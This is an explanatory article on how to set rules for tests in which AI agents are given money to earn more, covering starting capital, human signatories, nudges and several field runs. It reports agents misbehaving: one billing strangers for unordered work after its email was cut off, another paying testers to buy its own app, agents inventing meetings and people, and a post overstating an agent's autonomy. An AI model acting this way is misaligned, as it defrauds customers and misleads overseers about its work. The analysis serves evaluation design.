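# Rules for starting capital, human proxies and intervention in money-earning tests of AI agents

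## What a money-earning test is and what its rules must settle

A money-earning test gives an AI agent a sum of real or simulated money and scores it by what it earns. An agent here means an AI model that has tools, such as a browser, an email account or a bank card, and works in a loop, so it can act over many steps without a new request for each. Since 2025, several companies and hobbyists have given agents shops, apps and small bank balances and published the results. A final balance means little by itself because it depends on what the agent received at the start, how long it had, which tools it could use and what people did for it. Those terms have differed widely between attempts.

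### Suleyman's proposal

Mustafa Suleyman proposed the best-known version in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was running the start-up Inflection AI when he proposed the test, and now heads Microsoft AI. He presented it as a successor to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Chatbots could by then hold such a conversation. Suleyman told Bloomberg, in remarks that appear in Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, that passing showed nothing about what a system can do or whether it can plan.

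In Suleyman's "modern Turing test", an AI is given $100,000 and must try to turn it into $1 million. According to Bloomberg's June 2023 summary, which Mark Liberman quotes at length in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, the AI would research an opening in e-commerce, draw up blueprints for a product, find a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba, then write a listing and sell the item on Amazon or Walmart.com. Suleyman expected an AI to succeed within about two years. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes his instruction to the AI as "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". He expected the AI to negotiate contracts, deal with logistics firms and run marketing campaigns with "minimal oversight".

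Minimal oversight still leaves room for people. Analytics India Magazine quotes Suleyman as saying that a human would have to "approve various points, open a bank account, actually sign on the dotted line". Opening an account and signing are formalities that the agent cannot complete for itself, but someone who approves steps can also refuse them, and so shares in the decisions. If an agent proposes ten products and a person approves the one that sells, the person chose the successful product.

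Retellings of the test differ on how much human involvement it allows. *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a piece in the newsletter Metatrends written after an interview with Suleyman, allows none and asks whether an agent can make the million "without you lifting a finger". A reader of the electronics site Hackaday (2023) expected people to cheat by reading the test as "can a human, following an AI's instructions, turn $100k into $1M". Something close to this had already happened in March 2023, when the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 and the role of an entrepreneur, under the name HustleGPT. The model told him to buy a cheap domain name and set up a marketing site for eco-friendly products. Information Age judged that this fell short of Suleyman's test because the model had only outlined a strategy and drafted some copy.

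"A few months" is also vague, and the exact period makes a large difference to the growth required. To increase tenfold, the money has to grow by an average of about 115% a month over three months, or about 47% a month over six. The investor Nina Schick chose six months when she repeated the challenge in a 2024 speech, and thought success was three to five years away.

Suleyman restated the test on the social network X in January 2026: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026), dated 6 January, and TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a ‘test’ for Sam Altman* both give this wording. Suleyman called it the next big milestone he was watching for, so he evidently did not think any agent had reached it, although the two years he had allowed for it had ended in mid-2025.

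The new word, "legally", is a useful addition. In August 2026 one of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) billed strangers for work they had never ordered, and a test based only on the balance would have counted any money they paid as success. But the 2026 sentence also leaves out online retail and the period of a few months, so an agent could satisfy it by staking everything on one risky trade and winning. Liberman ran into this difficulty in 2023, when he had seen only a headline. He pointed out that people do not usually treat a trading program's profits as a measure of intelligence, or "at least not the intelligence of the system rather than its designer". The manufacturing and selling steps showed him that Suleyman had something else in mind, but the shorter version omits them.

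Both versions leave these questions open:

- Who pays for computing? Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of it, more than the $2,100 in cash they started with between them.
- How many attempts may an operator make before reporting one? A reader of Liberman's post asked how many failed products the AI gets on either side of a hit.
- Which approvals are formalities, and which amount to advice?
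- What happens after a restart? If the agent's computer freezes for three hours, as it did in a 24-hour run of July 2026, the rules have to settle whether the clock stops and whether a person may repair the machine.
- Does "make $1 million" refer to sales, profit or the final balance? An agent that buys $100,000 of goods, sells them at cost and repeats this ten times has sales of $1 million and no profit.

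### From a bank balance to a judgement about the agent

The test supports two inferences, one from the final balance to the quality of the agent's decisions and another from those decisions to some wider claim about the system. Liberman attacked the wider claim, writing that plenty of capable people would decline to play a product-development game or would play it badly, and that people in other fields could just as well define capability by the management of a lawsuit or a home renovation. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the post, replied that the test was never about human-level intelligence but about whether a system will by itself make a big difference in the world. Easwaran argued that anything that can "reliably" turn $100,000 into a million will soon have a great deal of wealth and power. This is close to Suleyman's own account, which focuses on what a machine can do.

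Easwaran's defence works only if the first link holds. A system that reaches the million because its owner keeps correcting it won't amass anything by itself. Rules about money, time and help affect whether this link holds, but they can't resolve Liberman's objection.

The final balance *W* can be written as a function of five things:

*W* = *f*(*D*, *R*, *H*, *M*, *L*)

Here *D* stands for the agent's decisions, *R* for the resources it received, *H* for human help, *M* for market conditions and *L* for luck. The test is meant to measure *D*. A difference in *W* between two agents reflects a difference in *D* only if the other four are equal or average out. An operator can give every agent the same resources, limit and record human help, start all the agents in the same market in the same week, and repeat the test often enough for luck to average out.

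### An example with mugs

Suppose a small firm gives an agent $500 and thirty days to make money from printed mugs. The firm is the operator, meaning it supplies the money, sets up the test and can change or stop it. The $500 is the starting capital, the cash the agent may spend at the outset. The supplied resources are this cash plus the web shop, payment account and computing that the firm also provides.

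The scaffolding is the software that turns the model into an agent. It includes the model's tools, its memory (such as a file of notes), its standing instructions and the loop that calls the model again after each step. A run is one attempt by one agent, from the first instruction to the stopping point. The stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that ends the run and sets the moment of scoring. In this case, the run ends at midnight on day thirty.

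The agent finds a supplier who charges $6 a mug and decides to order 80. The supplier wants a signature from someone who can be held to a contract, so the firm's owner signs, without changing the supplier or the quantity. She is acting as a human proxy, a person who does something that the agent has decided on but cannot legally or physically do.

The agent then prices the mugs at $9. The owner sees this and writes, "Similar mugs sell for $14." The agent raises its price. Her message is a nudge because it prompts the agent towards a decision without making the decision for it. If all 80 mugs sell at either price, the profit is $240 at $9 and $640 at $14, so $400 of the final $640 depends on her message. The account would show the same $1,140 if the agent had thought of the higher price itself.

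A rescue is an act that reverses or prevents a loss, a legal breach or a breakdown. If the agent had printed a football club's crest on the mugs and the owner had taken the listing down before anyone complained, that would have been a rescue. Nudges and rescues are both interventions. An intervention is any human act during a run that goes beyond what the rules provide for and changes what the agent knows, decides or can do. The signature is not an intervention if the rules provided for it.

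An agent may also stop working, and many operators don't want to stay up all night to restart it. An automatic continuation prompt is a message that software sends, without human involvement, to tell an idle agent to carry on. Bottleneck Labs used one in July 2026. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) describes a "heartbeat" loop that sent the agent the word "continue" at intervals for the whole 24 hours. Such a message adds no information, but it keeps the agent working, so the description of the scaffolding should include it.

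If an operator allows any amount of help in a test, it is hard to subtract the value of that help afterwards. The value grows with the resources available. The owner's remark was worth $400 on 80 mugs and would have been worth $4,000 on 800. The operator also cannot observe the same run without the remark. An operator therefore does better to fix the terms beforehand.

### Five conditions to fix in advance

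The rules of a money-earning test must settle the supplied resources, the time limit, the permitted tools, what human proxies may do, and how the operator logs and counts interventions.

The cash figure alone doesn't adequately describe an agent's starting resources. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the July run, in which the agent had $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. It also had a dedicated computer, unlimited use of the model and a working iPhone app with 61 users, and the team had arranged its App Store permissions beforehand so that Apple's human checks would not delay it. A month later the same company gave seven agents a similar sum, $300 each, with payment and email accounts but no product. Joske Vermeulen's *AI Startup Race Week 1 Results* describes seven agents that started with $100 each and an empty code repository.

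The same starting sum can be a balance the agent holds or a limit on what it may spend. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop, Andon Market. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, while SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna was to spend less than that amount on the company's credit card. An agent can count unspent money as its own wealth if it was given a balance, but not if it was given a spending limit, because the money then belongs to someone else.

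Time limits come with scoring rules. The July instructions told the agent that results after the deadline were invalid and that unspent cash would count for nothing, as 褚 reports. This agent therefore had good reason to spend everything, whereas under Suleyman's terms unspent money counts towards the million. The amount of work an agent can do in a day also varies between tests. Bottleneck Labs counted 72 hours by the clock in August. The agent in Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a small public run of autumn 2026, has 60 days but works only in scheduled sessions, a few times a day.

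The permitted tools range from a handful to a whole computer. Bottleneck Labs' agents had unlocked Macs. In *Project Vend*, a 2025 test, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop. The agent could search the web, take notes, chat with customers, set prices and use an email tool that sent no real emails. Anthropic attributed many of the shop's mistakes to scaffolding, meaning that the model needed more careful prompts and business tools that were easier to use. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager, another AI agent that could set sales targets. Results from that phase reflect the whole setup, and an operator who wants to attribute results to the model alone has to keep everything else constant.

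All of the physical businesses have needed human labour. Under Project Vend's instructions, Andon Labs would charge an hourly fee to restock the machine but answer questions for free, so labour counted as a business cost and advice did not. At Andon Market the founders signed the lease, which is plainly proxy work. They also helped with permits, which co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agent "sometimes struggled with". If the agent could in principle have finished the paperwork, this second kind of help made up for a weakness, and a rule that allows help with "legal matters" would fail to distinguish it from proxy work. Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers. Petersson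 claims that these businesses have no human "decision-makers", which is a narrower claim than having no human help.

Checking a claim like that requires a record of who made each decision. Someone on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that separate human from AI decisions at Andon Market. The reply, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, appeared under the agent's name. According to the reply, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and turns to "the Board" when tools break or when it is unsure of its strategy. A suggestion is likely to be worth most at those moments. In the mug example, the owner's one remark in thirty days accounted for well over half the profit, so a high share of unaided decisions is weak evidence that the agent produced the result without help.

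### The main field runs

| Operator | Date | Starting cash | Planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson Fall (HustleGPT) | March 2023 | $100 | Open |
| Anthropic and Andon Labs (Project Vend, first phase) | Spring 2025 | Left blank in the published prompt | About a month, as run |
| Andon Labs (Andon Market) | From April 2026 | $100,000, or a ceiling of that amount | Open; three-year lease |
| Vermeulen (AI Startup Race) | Spring 2026 | $100 for each of seven agents | More than one week |
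| Bottleneck Labs (one agent) | July 2026 | $350 | 24 hours |
| Bottleneck Labs (seven agents) | August 2026 | $300 each | 72 hours |
| Running Unattended | Autumn 2026 | $100 | 60 days |

None of these runs reproduces Suleyman's terms. Andon Market matches his starting capital, but its agent only has to make a profit, and the founders told Business Insider that they do not expect the shop to be lucrative. Running Unattended sets a higher target than his relative to starting capital, $10,000 in revenue from $100.

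## Three views of how much human help a test may allow

People who design money-earning tests have taken three positions on human help, partly because they are asking different questions. Suleyman lets people sign and approve while the agent does the work. Nof1, a company that studies how AI models trade, and Bottleneck Labs keep people out of the run. Andon Labs, Anthropic and a public project called the AI Village treat workers, and to some extent supervisors, as part of what the agent has to manage.

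### People may sign while the agent does the work

Suleyman's allowance for a human signature follows from what he wants to measure. Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* quotes him as wanting to know what a machine "can do" rather than whether it is intelligent. Fortune (2023) reports that he regards long-term planning as key to human intelligence. Choosing a product, bargaining with a factory and running a campaign all take planning, but signing a bank form doesn't. A bank that won't accept software as an account holder will reject any agent, however capable, so the rejection isn't evidence of the agent's ability.

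A sixteen-year-old who builds a profitable web shop may need a parent to sign for the payment account, but nobody credits the parent with the business. If a legislature allowed AI systems to hold accounts from next January, an agent that failed in December because it had no account could pass in January without any change to the model. The word "legally" in the 2026 wording that Agarwal reports makes a signatory even harder to avoid, because it rules out opening an account under a false name.

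Suleyman also expects companies to use AI systems that can sell, manufacture, hire and plan with "only a small team of human managers to oversee, double-check, implement". He calls this "artificial capable intelligence", which Language Log's extract from the press coverage describes as programs that set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. A test that keeps a few people involved resembles the use he expects.

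The argument is strong for signatures but weak for approvals, though Suleyman lists the two together, according to Analytics India Magazine. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. (An "operator" here is a user, not the organisation behind a test.) Unlike an observer, an approver can say no, and a refusal can be worth a great deal.

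Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 product ideas would make money. A human approver passes all 30 and rejects 56 of the other 70, which leaves 44 products on sale. Without suggesting anything, she has raised the share that make money from 30% to 68%.

Even a signer who adds no judgement can affect the result by being slow. In a Hacker News thread about Andon Market, one reader described following another project in which an agent was meant to run a farm. The agent seemed to have been stuck the whole time, waiting for its creator to put it in touch with someone. That is one spectator's impression, but a human proxy could delay the agent in any test that uses one, and a low score may be due to those delays.

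### Nobody touches the run

In autumn 2025 Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1 promised "zero human intervention" in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Every two to three minutes, software sent each model the latest prices and the state of its account. The model replied with one of four actions (bet on a rise, bet on a fall, hold or close), plus a size and an exit plan, and software carried out the trade. All six models had the same instructions and kinds of data.

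The general reason for such a rule, as the mug example showed, is that an operator can't observe the same run without the help, so she can't subtract its value afterwards. A more specific reason comes from Nof1's preparations, where small details in the prompts changed how models behaved. The early prompts listed market data from newest to oldest, and several models read it as oldest to newest even though a note explained the order. When the prompts used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, some models became indecisive. If a label can change what a model does with $10,000, so can a casual sentence from a person halfway through the run, and nobody could measure the effect.

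Trading suits this rule unusually well. A trading model doesn't need to sign a lease or phone a supplier, and Nof1 had connected the models to the exchange beforehand. The models also made decisions every couple of minutes, day and night, too often for a person to vet each one. Anyone can verify the trades on the exchange, but Nof1 kept the models' standing instructions private, though it published the prompts carrying market data.

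Those instructions show how much help can come before the start. In trial runs the models traded too often for tiny gains and lost their profits to fees. Nof1 then rewrote the instructions to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger positions, which a human trader would call advice. All six models received this advice, so they can still be compared with each other. But it weakens any claim that a model worked out for itself how to trade, though Nof1 asked only whether a model could do so "with minimal guidance".

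In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs took a similar approach with an ordinary business. According to *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent was given one instruction, "Grow this business as much as possible, now", and a day of continuous running time. More can go wrong in a business than in a trading account. When the agent tried to pay a supplier, it found that the bank's card-issuing interface was broken, a fault the team admits it hadn't adequately tested for. Under a strict rule against contact, that mistake counts against the agent. Fixing the interface during the run seems fair, since the error was the operator's, but the team could then no longer have claimed that nobody intervened.

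The same run also shows that "nobody" needs a definition. The agent wanted to promote its app on a forum for people with irritable bowel syndrome, so it emailed the forum's founder, Jeffrey Roberts, and got his permission. When a check designed to keep out bots blocked the agent, it asked Roberts to post for it, and he agreed. He didn't work for Bottleneck Labs, and the agent had found and persuaded him without help. A rule that excluded him but allowed customers would be hard to justify. The workable version of the rule bars contact by the operator and anyone acting for it, but doesn't restrict anyone else.

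### Workers and supervisors belong in the test

A human founder who hires a shop assistant and an accountant isn't cheating. Finding workers, briefing them and setting their hours is a large part of running a firm. A test that allowed no human workers would rule out nearly every shop, café and factory, leaving trading and software. It would also miss failures like one SFist reports at Andon Market, where the agent got the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule any staff.

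Anthropic drew a related lesson from its office shop, where an AI system told people what to order and stock. The shop lost money, but Anthropic still thought "AI middle-managers" were plausible before long, because companies could adopt an imperfect AI if it competed with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. If that is the standard, a test should allow human labour and put a price on it, as the shop's instructions did.

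Supervisors are harder to justify than shop assistants. Andon Labs' justification is that it wants to learn how much supervision an agent needs. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as wanting to understand how models behave in situations that will become common. Blooloop quotes the shop's launch post on "benchmarking how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold". For that purpose, a supervisor's interventions are part of the results. An agent that needs correcting twice a year deserves more trust than one that needs it twice a day, and an operator who never intervened could tell them apart only by the damage they did.

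Safety is another reason to allow intervention, because watching for scams has little point if staff may not stop them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes staff who could still monitor almost every customer interaction at its vending machines by hand, looking for problems such as scams and improper emails.

The AI Village gives several agents a computer each, a shared group chat and an open-ended goal. In its first season, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity. Spectators could originally write in the chat, but the team later experimented with closing it to them to see what the agents would do without suggestions. The team still counted it as a skill if an agent worked out for itself that sympathetic people might help and went to ask them. Separating help an agent seeks from unsolicited help is useful because unsolicited help mostly reflects the helper rather than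 the agent.

It is harder to separate a test's workers and customers from its operator when the same people hold several roles. In Anthropic's shop, Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and also played the wholesaler, without the agent knowing. The customers were Anthropic employees. One of them suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, and the agent launched a "Custom Concierge" service to do so. The suggestion would have been market information if it had come from a stranger, but it was a nudge from the operator because the customer worked for a company that was running the test. An operator who wants workers and customers in the test has to recruit them from outside, or at least record which role they were playing when they spoke.

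### The claim of no human "decision-makers"

Lukas Petersson claims that Andon Labs' shops and cafés have no human "decision-makers". Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that this claim leaves room for people who do physical work. Two full-time employees staff Andon Market. The agent chose them, but Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay.

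For routine matters this is believable. It is harder to reconcile with the company's assurance that "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone." If the assurance holds, some person can overrule a dismissal, and so makes at least one important decision. A Hacker News reader pointed out that either the agent can fire the staff, in which case their livelihoods do depend on it, or people vet its decisions and the experiment is weaker than the company suggests. Another reader proposed that a worker whom the agent fired would leave the shop and its accounts, while Andon Labs went on paying the wages from elsewhere. The decision would then count in full without harming the worker. The reader doubted that Andon Labs had set things up this way, but other operators could.

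The shop also has a board. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, the agent, named Luna, tells a reporter by phone that the board must approve large purchases and changes to policy or opening hours. But Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* lists opening hours among the things Andon Labs gave the agent authority over. Either the rule changed, or one of these accounts is wrong. If Luna's answer is correct, people at Andon Labs do decide some things, including large purchases, which a small shop's survival can depend on.

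The interview also describes human influence that a list of approvals would not include. The agent kept reordering bottled water until Leah Stamm, who handles approvals and fiscal matters for Andon Labs, asked it to think about whether the shop needed any. It cancelled the order and offered free tap water. Another time, she told it to "do the analysis, make the call" and stop deferring everything. That instruction could have affected every later decision, including those the agent made with no human involved, while the remark about water affected only one product.

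### The request for logs

The Hacker News reader who asked for logs wanted Andon Labs to list exchanges like Stamm's with the agent. Another reader, judging from experience with agents, expected frequent intervention.

Andon Market's post, the reply under the agent's name, gives examples instead of a list. According to the post, the agent approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed consignment deals for art and changed the staff's schedules, all without prior human approval. The post then changes the question by arguing that full autonomy is beside the point and that what matters is whether the agent "owns the outcomes", which it claims to do.

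This is false in the financial sense. Andon Labs holds the lease and put up the money. The agent has no property to lose, draws no salary and can't be sued. If the shop closes after a year, the company owes whatever remains due on the lease. A Hacker News reader had already observed that a person with an ownership stake still supplies the capital and takes any profit. Luna's answers to Sherwood News agree with that reader and contradict the post. Luna said that the shop belongs entirely to Andon Labs and that "they own the outcome".

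More charitably, "owns" could mean that success or failure reflects the agent's choices. People judge salaried managers by results even though the managers don't own their shops. But judging a manager fairly requires some idea of what the manager chose and what the board imposed. In this sense, the agent owns the outcomes only if it made the decisions. The reader had asked for evidence that it did, and the post simply assumes so, then uses that assumption to argue that the evidence isn't needed.

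Its examples are also weaker than they look. "No human approved those decisions first" could be true of the cancelled water order, since Stamm only asked a question. Prior approval is one way for people to shape a decision, and it may not be the main one in a business where staff talk to the agent all day.

An agent's account of its own actions is also poor evidence. The agent in Anthropic's shop described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It claimed to have attended its contract signing in person at the Simpsons' home address. Its internal notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. That agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in spring 2025. Andon Market uses a later model, which may invent less, but Luna's telephone interface still promised the Sherwood News reporter a call back, although Luna can't make outgoing calls.

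The agent's post, however frank, can't replace a log made by the software that carries messages, payments and tool calls. That software should record each one as it happens, including the staff's side of every conversation. Andon Labs probably has much of this material, since its launch post mentions monitoring every interaction. One Hacker News reader had heard that the company was preparing a public interface for it.

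### Ability and independence

People debating how much help to allow often confuse whether an agent can do the work of running a business with whether it could earn money without cooperation from the people who set it up. In a test of ability, a person may sign documents for the agent, because signing isn't the work being tested. This isn't allowed in a test of independence, because an agent that needs its owner's signature for any reason depends on its owner.

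In its report on the shop, Anthropic gave a commercial reason for the trial, that models are worth more if they can work for days or weeks without intervention. It also wrote that a self-improving AI that earned its own income without people involved would be "a striking new actor" in the economy and in politics. It added that people with bad intentions could use such systems to finance themselves, and that more advanced AIs might have their own reasons to acquire resources without oversight. That worry applies directly to an agent that can pay for its own computing and find its own signatories, but hardly to a shop manager with a helpful board.

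The two questions call for different rules about the same act:

| Human act | Testing ability | Testing independence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator signs a contract without changing it | Allow | Exclude |
| A worker on the operator's payroll stocks shelves | Allow, and charge the wage | Exclude |
| A worker whom the agent finds and pays from its takings stocks shelves | Allow, and charge the wage | Allow |
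| A stranger posts an advert because the agent asked | Allow | Allow |
| The operator suggests a better price | Exclude | Exclude |

Suleyman's allowance for signatures fits the column for ability. Easwaran defends the test on the grounds that anything able to multiply money reliably will soon have a great deal of power, and this defence needs the column for independence. Retellings that forbid the owner to help at all have moved from the ability column to the independence column, perhaps unintentionally. Andon Labs works across both. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide a mirage. Andon Labs nevertheless employs the staff, holds the lease and sits on the board, so Andon Market can show at most that an agent manages a shop well with that support.

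An agent's skill at the work can't easily be inferred from its ability to operate without human help, or the reverse. An agent may run a shop competently and still be unable to open a bank account. Bottleneck Labs' agent couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and bot detectors blocked many of its attempts to find customers. Those barriers matter a great deal to someone worried about AI systems earning money unsupervised, but a firm that wants an agent as its marketing manager can quickly remove them by having an employee do the posting.

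### Where the views still conflict

People who agree on what to test can still disagree, for example about what counts as starting capital. Nof1 can state each model's stake as $10,000 because it gave all six the same data and software. Andon Market's $100,000 leaves out the company's systems, its staff's advice and the publicity, so a competitor with the same cash but no press coverage would start with less. Several Hacker News readers thought people would visit mainly because an AI ran the shop, and according to the agent's post, some do.

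Operators also differ on how long to run their tests and how often to repeat them. Nof1 ended its season after a few weeks and concedes that early successes may be luck. Andon Labs has a three-year lease, long enough for the novelty to wear off, but it has only one shop on the street. Short runs are easier to repeat but less like what a business has to survive.

The tests also differ in the tools they allow. Nof1 allowed four actions and no web search, while Bottleneck Labs gave its agent an unlocked computer with administrator rights. When a checkout tool broke at Andon Market, the agent reported it to the board, whereas Bottleneck Labs' agent spent part of its single day trying different ways to pay a bill. When a tool breaks, someone has to decide whether fixing it restores the conditions the agent was promised or gives it an advantage.

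Suleyman's position depends on whether the person signing for the agent exercises judgement. A signer who must sign any lawful document the agent produces exercises none, but few owners would accept that rule with $100,000 of their own money at stake.

The hardest disagreement is over nudges. An operator who wants to adjust a result for nudges needs a stable estimate of how much one changes it, and the field runs offer little support for such an estimate. Stamm's question about bottled water ended a standing order. In Anthropic's shop, an employee questioned a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

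## Starting capital and the costs charged against it

A few days of ordinary work can earn as much as a tenfold return on a small starting sum, but not on a large one. A tenfold return on $300 is a profit of $2,700, which a freelance programmer who charges $100 an hour earns in 27 hours without risking the $300. A tenfold return on $100,000 is a profit of $900,000, which would take the same programmer 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

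Some simple algebra shows why. Let *K* be the starting capital, *r* the return on money the agent puts to work, and *E* any earnings that need no capital, such as fees for writing code. The final balance *W* and the multiple are then

*W* = *K*(1 + *r*) + *E*

*W*/*K* = 1 + *r* + *E*/*K*

If *E* is $2,700, the last term adds 9 to the multiple on a $300 stake and 0.027 on a $100,000 stake. With a small stake, the multiple mostly reflects how much the agent can earn by working. That is a real ability, but it has little to do with Suleyman's picture of an agent that pays a factory and sells the goods.

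Running Unattended is an extreme case, with a target of a hundred times the starting capital. Its agent sells a $39 guide to running agents like itself, so it needs 257 sales to reach $10,000. The agent had spent nothing by the end of the second day. The hard part is finding buyers, so the target would be about as hard to reach if the agent had started with $50 or $500.

Absolute profit has the opposite fault. At 4% interest, $100,000 in a savings account earns $4,000 in a year, which is more than the freelancer's $2,700 and takes no skill. An operator therefore needs to report both figures, along with what the same resources would have earned without an agent. That baseline is bank interest for cash, or what an existing business would have made that week.

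A small stake also rules out some kinds of business. Good Morning America reports that the agent at Andon Market had spent about $15,000 on stock and that the lease costs about $7,500 a month, so $300 would pay for little more than a day's rent. An agent's failure to build a successful shop with $300 is therefore not evidence of whether it could run one with enough capital.

### One agent, 24 hours and $350

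In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs ran an agent called Saul, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting. Saul took over GutCheck, an iPhone toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome. It had $350, with $100 on a virtual card and $250 in a bank account.

Saul began sensibly by checking GutCheck's cash, revenue, users and subscriptions. It found parts of the app to improve, but decided that promotion was a better use of a single day than programming. Login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta, so it ordered 50 testers for $99.50 from TestFi, a service that supplies people to try out apps. It set up the order to encourage the testers to pay for GutCheck, which Bottleneck Labs describes as paying users to buy the product. Saul also sent many emails to people who had tested the app earlier. In the last twelve hours it changed the price six times, going from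 a $4.99 annual plan to a free app.

GutCheck went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. Saul's balance fell from $350 to $250.50. The $99.50 difference is exactly the price of the testers, so Saul apparently bought nothing else. According to 褚, TestFi was ready to send the app to its testers only as the 24 hours ended, so the five new users must have come from somewhere else. The app was free by then, so the testers would have added users but no revenue.

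The $350 overstates what Saul could spend. Its session with the card provider had expired, and it logged back in with the wrong email address, which took it to an empty wallet. Saul couldn't access the $100 on the real card all day, and that money then went back into the closing balance. Saul caused part of this problem, but an operator who reports starting capital should still check that the agent can access it.

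Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447 in its headline, which is $347.50 more than the fall in the balance. The difference is most likely the cost of computing. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and Saul's model read 320.7 million tokens. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* gives a price of $5 per million input tokens, with 90% off for text still cached from an earlier request. Saul's input would have cost about $1,604 with no caching and about $160 if all of it had been cached. Leaving aside output and the fee for writing to the cache, a bill of $347.50 would mean that roughly 87% of the input was cached. That share is plausible for an agent that resends much of the same history to the model at every step, but it is inferred from list prices, not taken from an itemised bill.

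etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports the loss from the same run as about $100. Both figures can be right, because one covers only cash and the other apparently includes computing.

### Seven agents, 72 hours and $300 each

Bottleneck Labs ran its second experiment in August and published it on 5 September. This time the agents, each running on a different leading model, started without a product. They had search and browsing tools and could charge customers through the payment company Stripe. Bottleneck Labs told them to make as much money as possible, starting immediately.

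The seven agents made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails. Bottleneck Labs counted 76 paid advertising impressions, 11 real visitors and no users. The only revenue was $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents' combined balance fell by $359.80, from $2,100 to $1,740.20. According to etailment, computing cost $2,833.35.

The agent running on Qwen 3.8 sold audits of public software projects. When its email providers cut it off, it turned to Stripe, which delivers invoices by email, and sent strangers 50 invoices for between $49 and $599 each, $12,350 in total. Grok's agent sent invoices for another $81. Bottleneck Labs halted both runs and voided the invoices. The average Qwen invoice was $247, so two payments would have brought in more than the agent's stake. A scoring rule can exclude such income by counting only money that customers paid for something they ordered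 and haven't reclaimed. It should also exclude money that came from the agent or its operator, such as Grok's $5 and any purchases by Saul's paid testers.

The experiment shows that a failure on $300 can reveal little about a product. The agent running on GPT-5.6 offered to repair web pages and, as etailment reports, spent $58 on promotion. It got 48 unique visitors and one attempted order for $19, which the customer never paid for. If Bottleneck Labs' count of 11 authentic visitors across all seven agents is right, at most 11 of those 48 were real people, and each cost at least $5.27. Even if one real visitor in fifty would buy the service, the chance of no sale from 11 visitors would be 0.98¹¹, or about 80%. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 150 real visitors, at a cost of at least $790.

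At $5.27 per visitor and one buyer per fifty visitors, each $19 sale would cost over $260 in promotion, so more money wouldn't have made this business profitable. But a larger stake would have let the agent find that out and try something else.

Still, the agents spent an average of only $51 of their $300, leaving 83% unused, so they didn't fail because the money ran out. The small starting capital may explain their choice of business better than it explains the result. The agents running on Qwen, Grok, GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse 1.2 all chose services that needed no stock, and two of the four offered help with CVs.

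Bottleneck Labs designed, ran and scored both experiments and published the results itself. The press coverage adds little independent confirmation, since etailment relays the German site Golem.de, which reported the company's own account. A spectacular failure also attracts readers, and 褚 quotes one who called the July run an advertisement rather than an experiment because it was a single short attempt with no comparison. The company has, however, published full traces of the August runs, including every message and tool call, so readers can recount the totals.

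### Money that counts for nothing unless the agent spends it

褚 reports that Bottleneck Labs, in the same instructions that gave Saul the rule about unspent money, called the run the company's final review. It threatened to close the business for good and liquidate the assets if revenue and users hadn't grown substantially by the end.

An agent maximizing profit should spend a dollar only if the expected return is more than a dollar. If leftover cash is worthless, it should spend the dollar for any return at all. A $99.50 campaign that brings in $20 loses $79.50 under the first rule and gains $20 under the second. The second rule also makes it sensible for the agent to pay people to buy its own product, because the cash has no value until it comes back as revenue.

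Some readers compared the rule with budgets that a department must use up or see cut the next year. Another reader objected that pressure doesn't excuse deception, since the agent could have said it couldn't do the job. These positions are compatible, because the rule gives Saul a reason to waste money but doesn't justify trying to pass off paid testers as growth.

The rule also conflicts with the headline. Bottleneck Labs told Saul that money left in the bank would be worth nothing, then counted the $99.50 Saul spent as a loss. Under that rule, Saul's mistake was finishing with $250.50. The $447 fairly reflects what the run cost the operator, but it is a poor measure of how well Saul followed its instructions.

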